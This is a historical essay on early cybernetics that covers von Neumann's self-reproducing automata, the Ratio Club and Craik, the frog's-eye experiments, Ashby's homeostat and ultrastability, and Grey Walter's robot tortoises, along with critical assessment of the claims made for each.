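On 29 November 1946, von Neumann wrote to Wiener that the group had chosen the wrong object of study. Istrail and Marcus quote the letter at length in *Turing and von Neumann's Brains and their Computers*. Von Neumann argued that McCulloch, Pitts and Turing had shown "in absolute and hopeless generality" that a neural mechanism could do anything that someone could specify exactly. He concluded that studying an organism's behaviour could not reveal the details of its mechanism, and that only work at the scale of the cell and below could do so.

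Von Neumann doubted that existing methods of studying the brain were precise enough, and compared them to investigating a computer with a fire hose. He wrote that even the all-or-none part of the nervous system had a million times more units than ENIAC, the American electronic computer completed in 1946, which had about 18,000 vacuum tubes.

"I feel that we have to turn to simpler systems," he continued, in a passage that Numerico reproduces in *The New Machine*. He thought it a fallacy to argue that, because a neuron is a cell, researchers must study only many-celled organisms. He proposed studying viruses and bacteriophages (the viruses that infect bacteria), which are smaller than cells, although Numerico describes his alternative as a unicellular organism. Viruses reproduce, and he hoped that researchers could work out their structure completely.

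Von Neumann's criticism of the brain as a first subject was strong, but studying a virus instead would answer a different question. A virus has no nervous system, so a full account of one would not explain how an animal recognises a shape. A virus is also not a complete self-reproducing machine, because it depends on the cell it infects. Von Neumann and Wiener met to discuss the letter but did not settle the matter, and their research went in different directions.

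Von Neumann then asked what any machine needs in order to reproduce. A machine that carries a full description of itself seems to need a description of that description, and so on without end. At the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena in September 1948, he proposed avoiding this regress by using one tape in two ways. A constructor reads the tape as instructions and builds a new machine. A copier then duplicates the tape without interpreting it and puts the copy into the new machine.

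Living cells also use DNA in both ways. Istrail and Marcus overstate von Neumann's achievement when they credit him with proving the structure of the DNA copying mechanism five years before Watson and Crick. He worked out a logical arrangement and knew nothing about the molecule. They quote the biologist Sydney Brenner, who said that a historian relying only on publications would conclude that Watson and Crick's work depended on von Neumann's, but that neither side knew of the other's work.

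Von Neumann remained interested in the brain. He observed that organisms keep working despite faults, whereas computer designers make faults conspicuous so that engineers can find them. In work published in 1956, he showed how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts by repeating components and taking majority votes. If three copies each err independently 10 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time, provided the part that takes the vote never fails. Real voting parts do fail, so his design used large bundles of lines. According to *Three of von Neumann's Biological Questions*, by McCulloch, Gesteland and colleagues, he told the American Psychiatric Association that the known ways of stabilising nervous activity, including negative feedback, redundancy and the internal switching of Ashby's homeostat, were useful but inadequate.

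### Digital or analogue?

The case for a digital brain rested on the all-or-none nerve impulse. If only impulses matter, the logic of 1943 applies directly. Von Neumann's letter made the main counter-argument, that nerve cells work together with hormones, whose concentrations vary continuously, and that almost every feedback loop passes through both. At the Macy meeting of March 1950, the physiologist Ralph Gerard complained that the group had begun by talking as if the brain were a digital computer and had drifted into saying that it was one. Ashby discussed the homeostat, which worked with continuous currents, at a later meeting.

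Even impulses can carry a continuous quantity, because a nerve may signal a stronger stimulus by firing more often. Von Neumann pointed out that this code is imprecise but robust. If one pulse in a hundred is lost, the message is wrong by one per cent, whereas losing the first 1 of a ten-digit binary number makes it wrong by 512. He was still working on the comparison when he became too ill to deliver Yale's Silliman Lectures in 1956. His unfinished manuscript, *The Computer and the Brain*, was published in May 1958, according to MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*.

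Alan Turing took a different view in a 1948 report. He classed the brain as continuous and the computer as discrete, but thought a discrete machine could imitate a brain without losing its essential properties. He wrote that discreteness made a machine easier to analyse and "serves no evolutionary purpose". Numerico adds that simulating a brain this way does not reproduce the causes at work in it. Turing's argument makes the brain's continuity a weaker objection to computers, since a digital machine might still imitate a continuous brain well. But it left open which hardware to use for copying the way the brain works.

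Donald MacKay, a British physicist who had worked on analogue computing and the theory of information during the war, thought the brain was neither a digital computer nor an analogue one "in the conventional sense". He later said he had been led into brain research by wondering what else the brain could be.

### Craik and the Ratio Club

MacKay belonged to the Ratio Club, which the neurologist John Bates founded at the National Hospital in London. Husbands and Holland list 21 members in *The Ratio Club*, including Ashby, Grey Walter, Turing and the physiologist Horace Barlow. They met in a basement room to eat, drink beer and argue. Bates excluded professors so that nobody would defer to rank, and any member who became a professor was supposed to resign. McCulloch spoke at the first meeting, on 14 September 1949. The club met regularly until 1955 and held a reunion in 1958. Most members came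 from the brain sciences, whereas the American group had more mathematicians and spread its ideas into the social sciences.

Bates's notes for the first meeting contain the words "No Craik", underlined three times. Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist, had died in a cycling accident on the last day of the war in Europe, aged 31. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), he argued that thought predicts events using small-scale models of reality. Each model is a mechanism in the nervous system whose workings parallel those of the thing it represents. An animal with such a model can try out several actions internally, choose the best, and react to a danger before it arrives. Craik saw no reason in principle why a machine could not do the same.

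A simple feedback loop, such as a thermostat, acts only once there is an error, whereas a creature with the kind of model Craik described can avoid the error altogether. Craik said less about how nerve cells might build such a model.

Bates wanted only people "who had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared". Husbands and Holland support his claim of a strong independent British tradition, rooted in wartime radar, gunnery and code-breaking. Ashby had begun publishing on adaptive behaviour in 1940, three years before the founding American papers. Walter said the idea for his tortoises came from conversations with Craik, and in 1947 he wrote that the Americans were thinking along Craik's lines "but with much less sparkle and humour". British ideas also influenced the Americans, since Wiener and McCulloch both cited Craik with approval.

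The claim is convincing for Craik and Ashby but less so for the club as a whole. Bates's test concerned Wiener's 1948 book, so someone who had learned the ideas from Wiener in person could pass it. John Westcott, one of the first recruits, had just spent a year in Wiener's laboratory.

### The frog's eye

Barlow's experiments led towards the work that most changed McCulloch and Pitts's picture of the brain. He recorded from the frog's retina and found in 1953 that some cells compare the light in the centre of a patch with the light around it and respond strongly to movement. He suggested they might serve as fly detectors. Like earlier researchers, he mostly used small spots of light.

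In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana, McCulloch and Pitts tested a frog's vision with things that matter to a frog. A frog eats only what moves, and will starve among motionless food. The researchers placed a frog's eye at the centre of a grey aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across and moved shapes over its inner surface with a magnet held outside. They used a fine electrode to record impulses from single fibres in the optic nerve or from the fibres' endings in the brain. For each fibre, they tried to find what excited it most and which changes to the stimulus did not affect its response.

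Almost all the fibres fell into four groups, though the first two shaded into each other:

| Detector | What makes it fire | Width of view | Speed of fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained contrast | A sharp edge that enters and stays | About 2° | 0.2–0.5 m/s |
| Net convexity | A small dark object with a curved or pointed edge | About 7° | 0.2–0.5 m/s |
| Moving edge | Any edge, but only while it moves | About 12° | About 2 m/s |
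| Net dimming | A fall in light, especially in the centre | About 15° | About 10 m/s |

The convexity detectors surprised the team most. A fibre did not respond when an 8° dark square crossed its field edge first, but responded well when the square crossed corner first. It also did not respond when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the frog. It fired strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. If the object stopped within the field, the fibre kept firing until a tenth of a second of darkness ended the response.

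Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". The name fits the stimuli the fibres responded to, but the frogs lay still under a damp cloth, so the experiment did not show that the fibres make a frog snap at a fly.

The half-million fibres are thoroughly mixed up in the optic nerve, yet they end in the brain in four layers, one for each group. Each layer is an orderly map of the retina, and the four maps line up. The team cut the nerve in a few frogs and waited about three months for it to regrow. The fibres returned to their own layers and roughly to their old places. At first, one point in the brain received signals from a patch of the retina about 30° across instead of the usual 15°, but there were no serious errors.

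These results were evidence against the idea of the brain as a uniform net that receives a copy of the image and works out its meaning, because the retina had already sorted the image into features useful to a frog before any signal reached the brain. The regrown nerves were also evidence against a net that starts almost at random. In 1946 McCulloch and Pitts had argued that genes could specify only the general layout, and that the detailed connections must depend on chance and learning. The frog team concluded that any randomness in this system "must be at a very fine level indeed".

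The frog experiment undermined the hope of deducing the brain's organisation from general principles, without finding out which features a particular animal extracts. It did not contradict the theorems of 1943, because a net of logical neurons can also be wired to detect a small moving object. Lettvin and colleagues thought their results made the scanning mechanism proposed in 1947 unlikely in the frog. They left it open for other animals, because Pitts and McCulloch had devised it for a kind of form recognition that frogs do not have.

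## Ashby's homeostat, a machine that rewires itself until it is stable, 1946–1952

A frog inherits the wiring that detects a fly, but Ashby wanted to explain learned behaviour, such as a grown cat's habit of keeping the right distance from a fire. A kitten has no such habit, so something in its brain must change for the better as it learns. Ashby asked what sort of machine could do this without a designer inside it to choose the changes.

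Ashby estimated that humans have about 50,000 genes and ten billion neurons, so he argued that genes could not specify the brain's correct activity in detail. He also argued that a nerve cell could not follow its own rule about which activity is correct, because that depends on what everything else is doing. For example, an engine driver who closes the throttle by bending an elbow will open it with the same movement from the other side of the cab. Ashby concluded that genes fix a few general rules, much as the laws of chess leave open how any particular game will go. He also refused to explain an action by its later usefulness, holding that an animal or a machine acts as it does because its physical state at that moment allows nothing else.

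### Fields, step-functions and ultrastability

Systolic blood pressure is an essential variable because a man will soon die if it falls from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30. Hair length is not essential, since nothing important follows if it goes from four inches to one. The kitten has to find a way of behaving that keeps another essential variable, its skin temperature, within limits.

Ashby used a graph to define a "way of behaving". A system's state is the set of values its variables have at one instant. With two variables, each state is a point on a sheet of paper, and the system's behaviour over time is a path. The system's *field* is the pattern of paths from every possible starting point. Ashby called a system "absolute" if its present state alone determines what happens next, so that only one path leaves each point.

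A pendulum's angle and speed form an absolute system. Lengthening the string from 40 centimetres to 60 leaves the system absolute but changes its paths. A lasting change in behaviour is therefore a change of field, the full set of these paths, and it happens only if some quantity outside the system, such as the string's length, has moved from one constant value to another.

A living animal changes its behavior without an experimenter adjusting it, so the change must come from inside. Ashby's candidate for the mechanism was the *step-function*, a variable that stays constant and then jumps to a new value. The resistance of an electric fuse, for example, stays low until the current reaches a certain strength, and then jumps. Ashby called the states that trigger such a jump "critical states". A machine with hidden fuses will behave regularly in one way and then, for no visible reason, regularly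 in another. He thought this could end an old quarrel about whether animals are strictly determined or capable of spontaneous change, because a system that is determined when all its variables are counted can look spontaneous to an observer who doesn't see the step-functions.

An *ultrastable* system is absolute and contains so many step-functions that it will not run out of new values. Suppose that the critical states surround the safe region of the graph. While the system's path stays inside, no step-function changes. If the path reaches a critical state, a step-function changes value, and the system continues from the same point in a new field.

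Ashby worked through an example with two variables and four fields:

| Field | Starting point | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| I | X, inside the region | The path runs out to the fence at Y, and a step-function jumps |
| II | Y | The path meets the fence again at Z, and a step-function jumps |
| III | Z | The field has a stable resting point, but the path from Z leads outwards, and a step-function jumps |
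| IV | Z | The path leads back inside to a resting point, and the changes stop |

A field is replaced when it carries the system to the fence, so the fields that last are those that keep the system away from it. No part of the process involves comparing fields or identifying a good one. Ashby likened this to natural selection, in which organisms that die can no longer breed.

The example also shows that the process tests a field only along the path the system is following. The system abandons field III because it happened to be at Z, although the field would have been satisfactory from many other starting points. The system may also keep a field because its current path is safe, even though neighbouring paths lead out. Ashby admitted that some peculiar fields would stop the process without being stable. In practice, a later knock may push the system on to one of the bad paths and start the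 search again.

### The machine

Ashby completed the homeostat at Barnwood House in March 1948, using bomb-control units from the Royal Air Force, and described it in *Electronic Engineering* that December. The machine had four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top that could swing to either side. The angles of the four magnets were its main variables.

Each unit turned the angle of its magnet into an electric current:

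1. The magnet carried a wire that dipped into a trough of water. Electrodes at the two ends of the trough made the voltage change steadily along it, so the wire picked up a voltage that depended on the magnet's position.
2. This voltage controlled a valve (a vacuum tube), which let through more or less current.
3. A constant current balanced the valve's current when the magnet was central. The difference between the two was the unit's output. It was roughly proportional to the magnet's deviation and flowed one way or the other according to the side.

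Each of the homeostat's four units sent its output to the other three and back to itself. Four coils surrounded each unit's magnet, one for each incoming current, and together they pushed the magnet to one side or the other. Before reaching its coil, each current passed through a switch that could reverse its direction and a potentiometer that set its strength.

The water slowed the magnets enough that each one's speed depended almost entirely on the push it was receiving. If *x*₁ to *x*₄ are the four deviations, the speed of magnet 1 is roughly

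*a*₁₁*x*₁ + *a*₁₂*x*₂ + *a*₁₃*x*₃ + *a*₁₄*x*₄,

where *a*₁₂, for example, is the effect of unit 2 on unit 1. The other magnets follow similar equations, which makes sixteen effects in all. Each effect has a direction and a strength, so the machine had 32 controls. With some settings, all four magnets moved to the centre and resisted any attempt to push them away. With others, they swung outwards faster and faster.

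With its hand controls, the homeostat was an ordinary feedback machine that an operator could make stable or unstable. To make it ultrastable, Ashby instead passed the currents through a rotary stepping switch with 25 positions in each unit. Each position gave the incoming current a different strength and direction. He took the values from a published table of random numbers so that nobody had chosen them to suit the machine. The four switches had 25⁴, or 390,625, possible combinations.

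In each unit, a relay connected the magnet to the switch. When the magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, the unit's output became strong enough to close the relay, and the switch then advanced one position at regular intervals until the magnet came back within that limit. The magnets' angles represented the essential variables, the 45-degree limit represented the bounds those variables had to stay within, and the switch positions were the step-functions.

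If a single unit feeds only itself and the current pushes the magnet further out by half its deviation every second, a deviation of 5 degrees grows to 7.5, 11.3, 16.9, 25.3 and 38.0, and passes 45 degrees in the sixth second. The relay then closes and the switch moves. If the new position happens to reverse the push, the deviation halves every second and the switch stays where it is.

Chance played no part in the machine's operation. The random numbers were fixed once Ashby had wired them in, and the positions of the magnets and switches determined everything that followed. The settings were "random" only in the sense that their order had nothing to do with the problem.

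### What the homeostat did

Ashby recorded the magnets' movements as lines on a moving chart, with a stroke for each step of a switch. In the simplest run, one unit fed its output back to itself. The operator pushed the magnet aside, and it returned to the centre. The operator then reversed the connection between output and input. The magnet moved past the limit, and the switch moved one position, to a setting that happened to work. When the operator reversed the connection again, the magnet moved past the limit again, and three settings failed before the fourth worked.

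Any setting with the right direction would work here. If half the positions on the switch had the right direction, a search would take two trials on average, and about one search in sixteen would fail three times and then succeed. The longer search therefore doesn't indicate a fault.

Ashby could connect two units and treat one as an animal and the other as its surroundings. The operator controlled the effect of unit 1 on unit 2, and a stepping switch controlled the effect of unit 2 on unit 1. At first, when unit 2's magnet moved up the chart, unit 1's moved up as well. The operator then reversed the hand-controlled connection, and both magnets moved away from their central positions until unit 1's switch stepped once, to a setting that stopped them. After that, when unit 2's magnet moved up, unit 1's moved down. Ashby compared this with a rat that has learned to find food down the right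 fork of a maze and must now learn to go left.

A run with three units in a ring shows why a reversal in one place led to a reversal in another. Unit 1 acted on unit 2 through a stepping switch, unit 2 acted on unit 3 through a hand control, and unit 3 on unit 1 through a fixed connection. In the table, a plus sign means that one magnet moves the next in the same direction, and a minus sign means that it moves the next in the opposite direction.

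| | 1 → 2 (switch) | 2 → 3 (operator) | 3 → 1 (fixed) | Effect of going round the ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | + | + | − | −, opposes the disturbance |
| After the operator's reversal | + | − | − | +, runaway |
| After the switch has moved | − | − | − | −, opposes the disturbance |

The ring opposes a disturbance only if it has an odd number of minus signs. After the operator reversed one sign, the switch could restore stability only by reversing the sign it controlled. The machine kept changing its connections while the magnets were out of bounds, and it could stop only at a setting that included this second reversal. An observer who saw only the chart might wrongly suppose that the machine had worked out what the operator had done.

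The most revealing test used a complication that Ashby thought of only after building the machine. While three units were running together stably, he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they could move only as a pair. The system became unstable, and the switches stepped until they reached a new combination that made the magnets return to the centre after a push. When the operator gently lifted the fibre away, the system became unstable again, because the new connections worked only with the fibre in place.

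This is good evidence for the principle, because Ashby could not have prepared the settings for a constraint he had not yet imagined. It also shows that an ultrastable system adapts to all its particular circumstances together, including accidental ones, and may have to start again when an accidental one ends. The charts record single runs, two of which Ashby called typical, so they show what the machine could do but not how often it failed.

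### The wrongly connected autopilot

An automatic pilot that is correctly connected to an aircraft's ailerons, the hinged surfaces that control roll, is a stable system. If the aircraft tips to the right, the automatic pilot tips it back to the left. Ashby asked what would happen if a mechanic connected the ailerons the wrong way round. An ordinary automatic pilot would respond to a small roll by increasing it, and would keep increasing it. A homeostat in its place would also increase the roll, but only until the roll reached the limit. Its switches would then step until they reached a setting that brought the aircraft level, and from then on it would correct every roll. Ashby conceded that the homeostat was not well suited to flying and would need a gyroscope.

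A stable system corrects disturbances, and an ultrastable system can also correct the connections it uses to do so. This greatly reduces what a designer has to specify. According to Ashby, an ordinary linear system with a thousand variables needs at least a thousand correctly adjusted settings, while an ultrastable system of that size needs only about six things specified, such as where the limits lie. That could explain how a limited number of genes might produce a well-adjusted brain. But an ultrastable system has to search for the settings the designer leaves out, and the time this takes became the main difficulty for larger machines.

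The autopilot example also depends on where the limit is, because the aircraft must survive the roll that triggers the search and then every bad setting it tries before finding a good one. Ashby stated that in animals, too, the step-functions must change before the essential variables reach the limits of survival.

### Whether animals are ultrastable

Ashby's best biological example was *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives attached to an object, inside a tube it makes, and draws in food on a current of water. The zoologist Herbert Jennings had directed a cloud of carmine grains at it. At first *Stentor* swallowed the grains. Then it bent to one side, and if the grains kept coming, it briefly reversed the current. Next it contracted into its tube for about half a minute. If it met the grains again when it came out, it contracted at once, without repeating the earlier reactions.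 After ten or fifteen minutes of this, it broke loose and swam away.

Jennings concluded that an injurious condition keeps an organism's behaviour changing until some change brings relief. Ashby pointed out that Jennings had given no physical reason why the useful change should be the one that lasts, and offered ultrastability as the reason. Ultrastability broadly fits Jennings's account, but *Stentor* usually tried its reactions in the same order, beginning with the one that least disturbed its feeding. That is a more efficient search than stepping through random numbers. Natural selection could have produced that order, so ultrastability might explain why the changes stop but not why they come in a sensible order.

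A second case came from the psychologist O. H. Mowrer, who put rats in a box with an electrified floor and a pedal that stopped the shocks. A rat would jump, squeal, run and bite the floor until it happened to press the pedal. After about ten trials it usually went straight to the pedal. Ashby supposed that the shocks raised the excitation in the rat's brain until step-functions changed the links between sensation and movement. The links would keep changing until the shock produced the movement that ended it.

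Ashby also argued that learning animals must be ultrastable. If a drug slows a frog's heart in every test on one day and speeds it up in every test the next morning, some variable must have changed overnight. Because the results were consistent within each set of tests, that variable must have stayed constant during each set. It therefore behaved as a step-function. The same reasoning applies to any animal that changes from one regular way of behaving to another. If the animal has many such variables and learns by trial and error, Ashby said, it meets the definition of an ultrastable system.

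The reasoning is valid for sudden changes between steady habits. It doesn't cover an animal that improves a little on every trial, because there is no steady period from which to infer a constant variable. Ashby could describe gradual improvement as a long series of small jumps, but he would then be assuming step-functions rather than deducing them. The word "must" was too strong. The deduction also doesn't show what the step-functions are made of.

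### Turing's suggestion

In November 1946, more than a year before the homeostat worked, Turing wrote to Ashby about the ACE, the digital computer he was designing at the National Physical Laboratory. In the letter, which Greif (2018) quotes at length in *The Action of the Brain*, Turing said he was more interested in modelling the brain's action than in the practical uses of computing. He said the ACE could try out variations of behaviour and accept or reject them "in the manner you describe", because with suitable instructions in its memory it could model any other machine. He advised Ashby to experiment on the ACE "instead of building a special machine" (quoted on ashby.info, the online archive of Ashby's papers).

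Turing was right in principle, and Ashby agreed. According to the Archives Hub catalogue's summary of a later letter, Ashby told Turing that the homeostat was finished and that the ACE could probably imitate it. But in 1946 the ACE existed only as a design. A reduced version, the Pilot ACE, first ran a program in May 1950, two years after Ashby had a working machine.

The hardware was available sooner than a computer simulation, and it also tested whether the principle would work with imperfect parts, because its magnets, water and valves obeyed Ashby's equations only approximately. A programmer simulating the glass fibre would have had to write down how it restricted the two magnets, whereas Ashby only had to attach it. Asaro describes such machines as mediators between neurons and behaviour. The fibre experiment fits that description well, since Ashby could handle the model much as a physiologist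 handles an animal.

A deeper difference, according to Greif, is that Turing usually treated the learning machine as self-contained, with the experimenter supplying its input, while Ashby included the surroundings in the model from the start. For Ashby, the best evidence was a machine that could function in a changeable world. The contrast is fair to their theories, but the homeostat's own "world" was very small, consisting of other units of the same kind, an operator's hand and sometimes a fibre. Greif also notes that because Ashby built his machines in metal, they were less universal and less adaptable than programs. To test an ultrastable system with a hundred variables, he would have had to build a hundred units, whereas a programmer with a large enough computer could have changed a number in the program.

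### Praise and doubt

In January 1949, *Time* magazine described the homeostat as "the closest thing to a synthetic brain so far designed by man". In the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener called Ashby's idea of a random mechanism that finds its own purpose "one of the great philosophical contributions of the present day", and predicted that it would be useful in automation.

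Wiener based this judgement on a comparison with Darwin's theory of natural selection. Living things vary in many directions, and the badly adapted ones disappear, so the survivors look as if someone had designed them. Similarly, in a haphazardly built machine, patterns of activity near equilibrium last and the others soon pass. A later observer sees mostly the lasting patterns, so the machine appears purposeful. Wiener added that in the great majority of cases a machine designed to avoid breakdown "will look for purposes which it can fulfill".

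The comparison explains well how a machine can come to fit its surroundings without anyone planning it. But Wiener's last claim goes beyond what the homeostat did, because Ashby had chosen the variables that mattered, set the limit at 45 degrees, and wired the relay that moved the switches. The machine found its own way to keep the magnets near the centre, but it could not acquire a different goal. Natural selection also sets an animal's most basic limits in advance, so this is a problem for Wiener's wording more than for Ashby's theory.

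Ashby presented the machine at the ninth Macy conference in March 1952. The published session is listed on ashby.info as "Homeostasis". Sceptics at the conference asked whether a random search followed by rest is learning. Tossing a coin until it lands heads is also a random search that stops at a success, but nobody would say that the coin had learned.

Part of the objection can be answered. Unlike a coin that has landed heads, a homeostat that has settled has gained an ability, because it corrects pushes that played no part in the search and that it would have made worse beforehand. The word "rest" is also misleading, since it describes only the magnets. A thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady by being active, and Ashby held that the constancy of essential variables often depends on vigorous change elsewhere. He had defined his problem as explaining why behaviour changes for the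 better, and by that standard the homeostat did learn.

The objection is stronger if learning means keeping what earlier experience has taught. In the run with a single unit, the operator's second reversal restored the original connection, for which the machine's initial setting had worked. A trained animal returned to a familiar task would be expected to do better than a beginner. But each new adaptation in the homeostat replaced the one before, and the machine kept no record of the old setting, so it had to search again and needed four trials where the first reversal had needed one.

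## Grey Walter's tortoises, lifelike behaviour from two valves, 1948–1953

Ashby's homeostat sat on a bench, and its surroundings were mostly other parts of the same machine. Grey Walter wanted a model that would find its way around a real room. According to Rettschlag's *Maschinenverhalten. Die kybernetischen Schildkröten von Grey Walter* (2025), he nicknamed the homeostat *Machina sopora*, the sleepy machine, and compared it to a cat or dog by the fire that stirs only when disturbed. He gave his own robots the mock-biological name *Machina speculatrix* because they explored.

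Walter worked at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol. He built the first two tortoises, Elmer and Elsie, at home with Vivian Dovey, his wife and fellow researcher, using some gears from old clocks and gas meters. It is uncertain when they built them. In February 1948 the New Zealand Press Association's *American Brain Expert’s Ingenious Toy Tortoise Has Human Fallibilities* credited him with a toy tortoise that had microphones, temperature gauges and cells for recognising colour. Elmer and Elsie had none of these, so the report may describe a plan. Holland records in *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003) that Walter's son remembered discussing his father's work that spring and was certain that nobody mentioned a robot. The *Daily Express* reported in December 1949 that Elmer was more than a year old, which suggests he was built in the second half of 1948.

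### Two elements, seven modes

Walter thought that a model with as many working parts as the brain has cells would be too large and expensive and would use too much power. He asked whether the brain's abilities might depend less on the number of its units than on "the richness of their interconnexion", and thought a machine with two or three elements could test this idea.

Walter began by calculating that 1,000 elements could be connected in about 10^300,000 ways, a figure that follows if each of the 999,000 possible one-way links between them is either present or absent. He supposed that each pattern could produce a different response, and thought this would leave enough responses for any creature even if many millions of the patterns were useless or fatal.

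For two elements, A and B, which produce behaviours *a* and *b*, he listed seven modes:

| Mode | State of the elements | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| O | Neither is active | None |
| A | Only A is active | *a* |
| B | Only B is active | *b* |
| A + B | Both are active, independently | *a* and *b* mixed |
| A → B | A drives B | *b*, under A's control |
| A ← B | B drives A | *a*, under B's control |
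| A ↔ B | Each drives the other | *a* and *b* alternate |

An observer could identify the first four modes by watching. Walter said an experimenter would have to interfere with the system to identify the other three, because B acting by itself may look the same as B driven by A.

McCulloch and Pitts had shown that many different nets can behave identically, so the number of wiring patterns is a poor guide to the number of useful behaviours. The tortoise was a better argument than the count of connections, because it showed what a particular pair of elements could do.

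### The machine

Each tortoise had three wheels. The front wheel drove and steered, and the two rear wheels followed. One motor rolled the front wheel forward, and another turned it about a vertical column, always in the same direction and through as many full circles as necessary.

The same column carried a photocell, which therefore always pointed where the front wheel was heading. A shroud admitted light only from the front. The shell hung loosely from a rubber mount. When the shell bumped into something or tilted on a slope, a metal stick touched the ring around it and closed a switch.

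Between these two sensors and the two motors were two valves, each with a relay. Walter (1953), in *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, counted the valves as the animal's two nerve cells. They worked as an amplifier with two stages:

1. In the dark, valve 1 passes a strong current, which holds relay 1 on. It also keeps the voltages on valve 2 low, so relay 2 stays off.
2. Moderate light on the photocell slightly reduces valve 1's current. The reduction is too small to release relay 1, but valve 2 amplifies it and switches relay 2 on.
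3. Bright light reduces valve 1's current so much that relay 1 drops out as well.

One photocell thus gave the machine two thresholds, a low one after two stages of amplification and a high one after a single stage.

Each relay sent current to the driving motor when it was on and to the steering motor when it was off. Relay 2 delivered full power, and relay 1 delivered about half because its current passed through a small headlamp and a resistor. The table below follows from these rules and uses the letters Walter gave the four patterns in notes of about 1960. *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015), an online technical history, gives the relay states.

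| Pattern | Condition | Relay 1 | Relay 2 | Driving motor | Steering motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, exploring | Dark | On | Off | Half speed | Full speed |
| P, approaching | Moderate light | On | On | Full speed | Off |
| N, turning away | Bright light | Off | On | Full speed | Half speed |
| O, escaping | Shell displaced | On, then off | Off, then on | Half, then full | Full, then half |

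### Exploring and approaching

In pattern E, the front wheel rolls slowly while it turns, so the tortoise moves in loops, like a point on the rim of a rolling wheel. The photocell sweeps the horizon as the tortoise moves.

When the photocell detects a light, the steering motor stops, the wheel stays at the angle it had reached, and the tortoise speeds up. Unless the wheel is pointing straight ahead, the tortoise travels along a curve and the light soon leaves the photocell's view. Relay 2 then opens and the steering motor starts again. The wheel may have to make nearly a full turn before the photocell detects the light again, but by then the tortoise is facing it more directly. After several such corrections, the tortoise is heading almost straight for the lamp.

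Walter classed this as negative feedback, since the error shrank as the machine advanced. The feedback was crude because the circuit registered only whether enough light was reaching the photocell, not how far off course the tortoise was.

A capacitor between the valves helped the tortoise respond to faint lights. It passed on sudden changes more strongly than steady levels, so a distant light stopped the steering only for a moment. The tortoise moved a little towards the light and then resumed its search. On each sweep the light was slightly stronger and the pause slightly longer, until the machine was close enough for a second, direct connection between the valves to keep relay 2 closed.

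The intensity of light from a small lamp falls with the square of the distance. Suppose a lamp is just strong enough to close relay 2 from four feet away, and relay 1 drops out when the light is 16 times stronger, which happens at one foot. The steering motor then restarts at half speed and the tortoise swerves away. When the light weakens enough or passes out of view, the machine returns to another pattern, so it should hover around the lamp at a distance. Walter said that it looked for an optimum of light, not a maximum.

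### How contact overrides light

When the shell moves, its switch connects the output of valve 2 back to the input of valve 1 through a capacitor. Any signal at valve 1 now returns larger and goes round again. This positive feedback turns the amplifier into an oscillator, and the two relays open and close alternately about once a second.

The tortoise therefore alternates between steering hard while pushing gently and pushing hard while steering gently. Walter set the timing so that the first movement takes about a third of each cycle and the second takes two-thirds. The machine butts, turns and butts again until it gets free or pushes the obstacle aside. After the shell swings back, one more oscillation helps carry the machine clear.

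Contact took priority over light without a separate component to set priorities. The same two valves handled both, and they could not amplify the photocell's signal while oscillating. Light still had some effect, because Walter's 1953 description has it shortening the oscillation cycle when it reached the photocell, so a tortoise struggled more hastily near a lamp than in the dark. Walter therefore overstated slightly when he called the oscillating circuit "quite blind to outside information" in notes of about 1960.

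The oscillation is also the last of Walter's seven modes. Normally valve 1 drives valve 2. The shell switch adds a single link from valve 2 back to valve 1, so each valve drives the other and the behaviour alternates. This is the best support for Walter's hypothesis in the tortoise, since one extra connection produces a new behaviour with no extra cells. The oscillation also helps the tortoise reach a lamp behind a stool. It would stay pressed against the stool if it kept steering for the lamp, but it stops responding to the lamp for a few seconds and so has a chance of getting round.

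### Two equal lights

Medieval philosophers discussed an ass, named after Jean Buridan, that starves midway between two identical bundles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Walter claimed that the tortoise escaped the dilemma and listed this as a kind of free will.

A tortoise facing two equal lamps heads for one of them because its rotating photocell reaches them one after the other. If the lamps stand 30 degrees to its left and right, and the photocell starts by pointing straight ahead and turns anticlockwise, it reaches the left-hand lamp after 30 degrees and would not reach the right-hand one until it had turned through 330. The left-hand lamp stops the steering, and the tortoise moves towards it.

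Walter warns in his notes that the tortoise will not always end up at the lamp it detects first. If it loses the left-hand lamp on the way, its photocell may have to turn most of the way round to find that lamp again, and may detect the right-hand one first. Small differences in the starting angle can therefore change the whole route, although every step is mechanically determined. If the tortoise does reach one lamp, the light may become too bright and drive it towards the other.

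Walter pointed out that two fixed photocells would make the machine a better guided missile, because it would keep more closely to its beam. But someone would have to aim it first, and it would not search the room or solve Buridan's dilemma.

The mechanism answers the puzzle of Buridan's ass but doesn't settle the question of free will, and Walter seems to have known this. In a 1963 radio talk that Rettschlag quotes, he argued that anyone who thinks free will is more than the tortoise's process can no longer define it as the ability to choose between equal alternatives. On this reading, the tortoise is a good counterexample to that definition.

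### Returning to the hutch

Walter gave the tortoises a hutch with a battery charger and a 20-watt lamp inside. The scheme relied on the valves amplifying less as the battery ran down, which meant relay 1 needed a stronger light before it would drop out.

With the earlier figures, a freshly charged tortoise turns away one foot from the lamp. If a weak battery makes relay 1 need four times as much light, the turning point moves in to six inches. With an even weaker battery, pattern N never begins, and the tortoise keeps approaching until it is inside. There the charger was to hold it still until the battery was full. The lamp would then repel it again, and it would leave. The failing battery changed the response to light directly, without any part that measured hunger.

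Holland found no record that the whole recharging cycle ever worked. Walter admitted that most of his creatures, if left alone, would "perish by the wayside" with flat batteries. The hutch eventually caught fire from its lamp, and nobody fitted a charging system to the replacement. *Grey Walter's Tortoises* reports that low-battery homing has not appeared in the one restored tortoise or in modern replicas, though it suggests that fine adjustment of the relays might produce it. A 1951 magazine article attributed the homing to a different cause, a battery too weak to turn the steering motor.

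Later summaries often leave out this doubt. *Neurorobots as a Means Toward Neuroethology and Explainable AI* (2020), for example, reports as fact that a tortoise with low batteries went to its hutch. The tortoises could drive into a lighted hutch, but nobody has shown that they did so because they needed power.

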